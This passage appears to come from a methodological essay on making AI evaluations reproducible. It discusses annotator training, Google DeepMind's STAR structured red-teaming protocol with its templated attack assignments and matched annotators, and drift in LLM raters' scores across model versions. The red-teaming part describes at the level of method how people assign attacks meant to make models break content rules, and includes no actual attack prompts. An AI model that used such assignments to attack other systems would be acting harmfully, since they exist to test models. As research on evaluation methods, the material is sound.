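Results were more encouraging for school essays. Two trained people had marked each of the English essays that Sunkavalli used to test AI raters. Their average scores differed by only about 1% of the scale, though their scores for individual essays correlated at just 0.62 to 0.77. Training may therefore align how severely people mark more easily than how they judge particular pieces of work. However, the 1% difference is good evidence of similar severity only if the same two people marked every essay in a set. If many markers took turns,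 their differences in severity would have averaged out.

Detailed guidelines have an equally mixed record. Crowdworkers' agreement on information content ranged from 0.09 to 0.54 across different groups' guidelines, so the wording may matter a great deal, although the workers also differed. But in the study of legal answers, lawyers with detailed checklists recovered the intended ranking far less well than lawyers who simply chose the better answer.

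None of these studies randomly assigned annotators to more or less training. An experiment that did so, with several teams in each condition, could measure whether training makes different teams' results more similar. That matters more here than whether training raises agreement within each team.

### Structured red teaming

STAR, a red-teaming method from Google DeepMind, tightens the protocol for both the attack and the judging. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) used it to collect 8,360 conversations from 225 red teamers. A program generated each red teamer's assignment from a template. The assignment specified which rule to try to make the model break, how adversarial to be and what kind of use to imitate. For rules on hate speech and stereotypes, it also named a demographic group to target. Red teamers chose the topic themselves. The organisers paid them for their time, so nobody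 earned more by rushing.

Two teams using the same template would spend their attempts on a similar mix of rules and groups, which removes one reason for their success rates to differ, though differences in skill would remain. Weidinger and colleagues make a similar case for comparability, but they ran the protocol with a single pool of people, so their data can't show how closely a second team's results would match the first's.

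STAR's assignments steered attacks towards race, gender and medicine, as the organisers intended, but did not make them more varied. The researchers sorted conversations from STAR, Anthropic's 2022 exercise and a public exercise at the DEF CON hacker conference into 20 topics. The three largest topics held 56% of STAR's conversations, compared with 52% of Anthropic's and 43% of DEF CON's. The exercises also differed in their participants and target models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

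In a study by Weidinger and colleagues, two annotators rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their ratings. If the ratings differed by at least two points, a third person read both explanations and gave another rating. Agreement was still moderate, with an alpha of 0.50, which the team considers comparable to earlier exercises. Some disagreements arose because the rules left questions open, such as whether a fictional story that contains stereotypes counts as a violation. A clearer definition could settle those cases.

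STAR also matches annotators to the group that an attack targets, so that Black women, for example, judge attacks on Black women. To test the effect of matching, the researchers had people outside the target group judge some of the conversations too. Group members said the model had broken the rule in 45% of cases. The paper reports the outsiders' figure as 30% in the text and 39% in a table, but the same table lists 41% for both hate speech and stereotypes, which would make the combined figure 41%. The true gap is therefore probably closer to 5 points than to 15. The difference was statistically significant for hate speech (50% against 41%) but not for stereotypes (44% against 41%).

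Choosing annotators to match a particular group determines whose standard the evaluation uses. It also makes teams more comparable, because part of their composition is fixed. Matching attackers to the target group made no significant difference to their success.

### Do automated raters remove the variation?

A language model used as a rater doesn't get tired, and it can be given the same instructions before every item. It also tends to give an item similar scores on repeated runs. In Sunkavalli's essay study, nine of the 12 models reached a reliability of 0.8 with a single run, and the other three needed two. Averaging more runs makes such scores steadier but not more accurate. The best model came closer to the human scores than two trained people came to each other on only one of four sets of English essays.

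Changing the model that does the scoring can affect results more than changing the trained person who does it. On the English essays, the two human markers differed by about 1% of the scale, while the models' average scores were spread over 15% to 33% of it. The eight automated judges also gave different attack success rates for the same responses.

A new version of the same model may also apply a different standard. Sunkavalli had older and newer models score the same Portuguese essays:

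| Change of model | Change in average score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups, standards would appear to fall sharply even if the students wrote equally well. The school may not be able to keep the old version; the provider withdrew Sonnet 4 during the study. These models are no longer the newest, but any later upgrade could also change the results.

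Organisers can detect most such shifts by scoring the same 20 essays with both versions. This would have revealed four of the five changes at least 86% of the time, while the smallest change needed about 100 essays. Calibrating each version on 100 human-scored essays removed the spurious 133-point fall on average, and the remaining error was usually no more than about 13 points.

Calibration did not make the models reliable enough to be used alone to decide who passes. After calibration, one severe model still put 26% of all essays on the wrong side of the pass mark.

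Two other changes to the protocol had clearer effects. Asking for each quality in a separate request roughly halved the tendency of one general impression to influence all the scores. Rewording the instructions barely changed how the models ranked by severity on Portuguese essays (rank correlation 0.89), but changed it considerably on English ones (0.56). Anyone who repeats an automated evaluation therefore needs the exact instructions as well as the model's version.

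Agreement between AI raters has the same weakness as agreement inside a human team. Sachdeva and Boudol found that nine models agreed well about whether comments called for violence (an alpha of 0.758), but they didn't use the answer options as an ordered scale, where each step up requires a more hateful comment. In a wider set of 33 models, more capable ones were generally less likely to flag comments as hateful (a correlation of 0.52). Replacing a rater with a more capable model could therefore lower the measured amount of hate speech even if the comments stayed the same.

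### The cost of strictness

A red teamer with a fixed assignment has less chance to find a failure that the organisers didn't foresee. STAR reduces this risk by having red teamers record any other rules the model broke. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that fixed assignments may make it harder for specialists to use their expertise, and suggest offering specialists the assignments as starting points.

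It is unclear how much strict protocols narrow the search in practice. The researchers' comparison included real conversations that users had flagged for bad model behavior. About 30% of these concerned advice and recommendations and 13% concerned software or images, compared with 1% and 0% in STAR. But the two open-ended exercises mostly missed these topics too, so letting people choose what to attack doesn't guarantee that they will cover what goes wrong in ordinary use. An exercise could assign some attempts so that results can be compared, and leave the rest open.

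Strict annotation protocols can hide disagreement that might have been informative. Suppose half of all annotators would call a copied reply humanlike. Teams of ten whose members work independently would typically report humanlike rates between 34% and 66% for such replies, and readers could see from the low agreement that the question divides people. If each team first discusses the question until everyone adopts one rule, some teams will report 0% and others 100%, all with perfect agreement. The discussion replaces noise within teams with a bias that differs between teams, and no team can detect that bias on its own.

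Organisers can preserve a record of disagreements between annotators by saving each person's independent rating before any discussion. STAR keeps both original ratings alongside the arbitrator's. A second team can then see which cases the first team's annotators disagreed on and check whether its own annotators disagree on the same ones.
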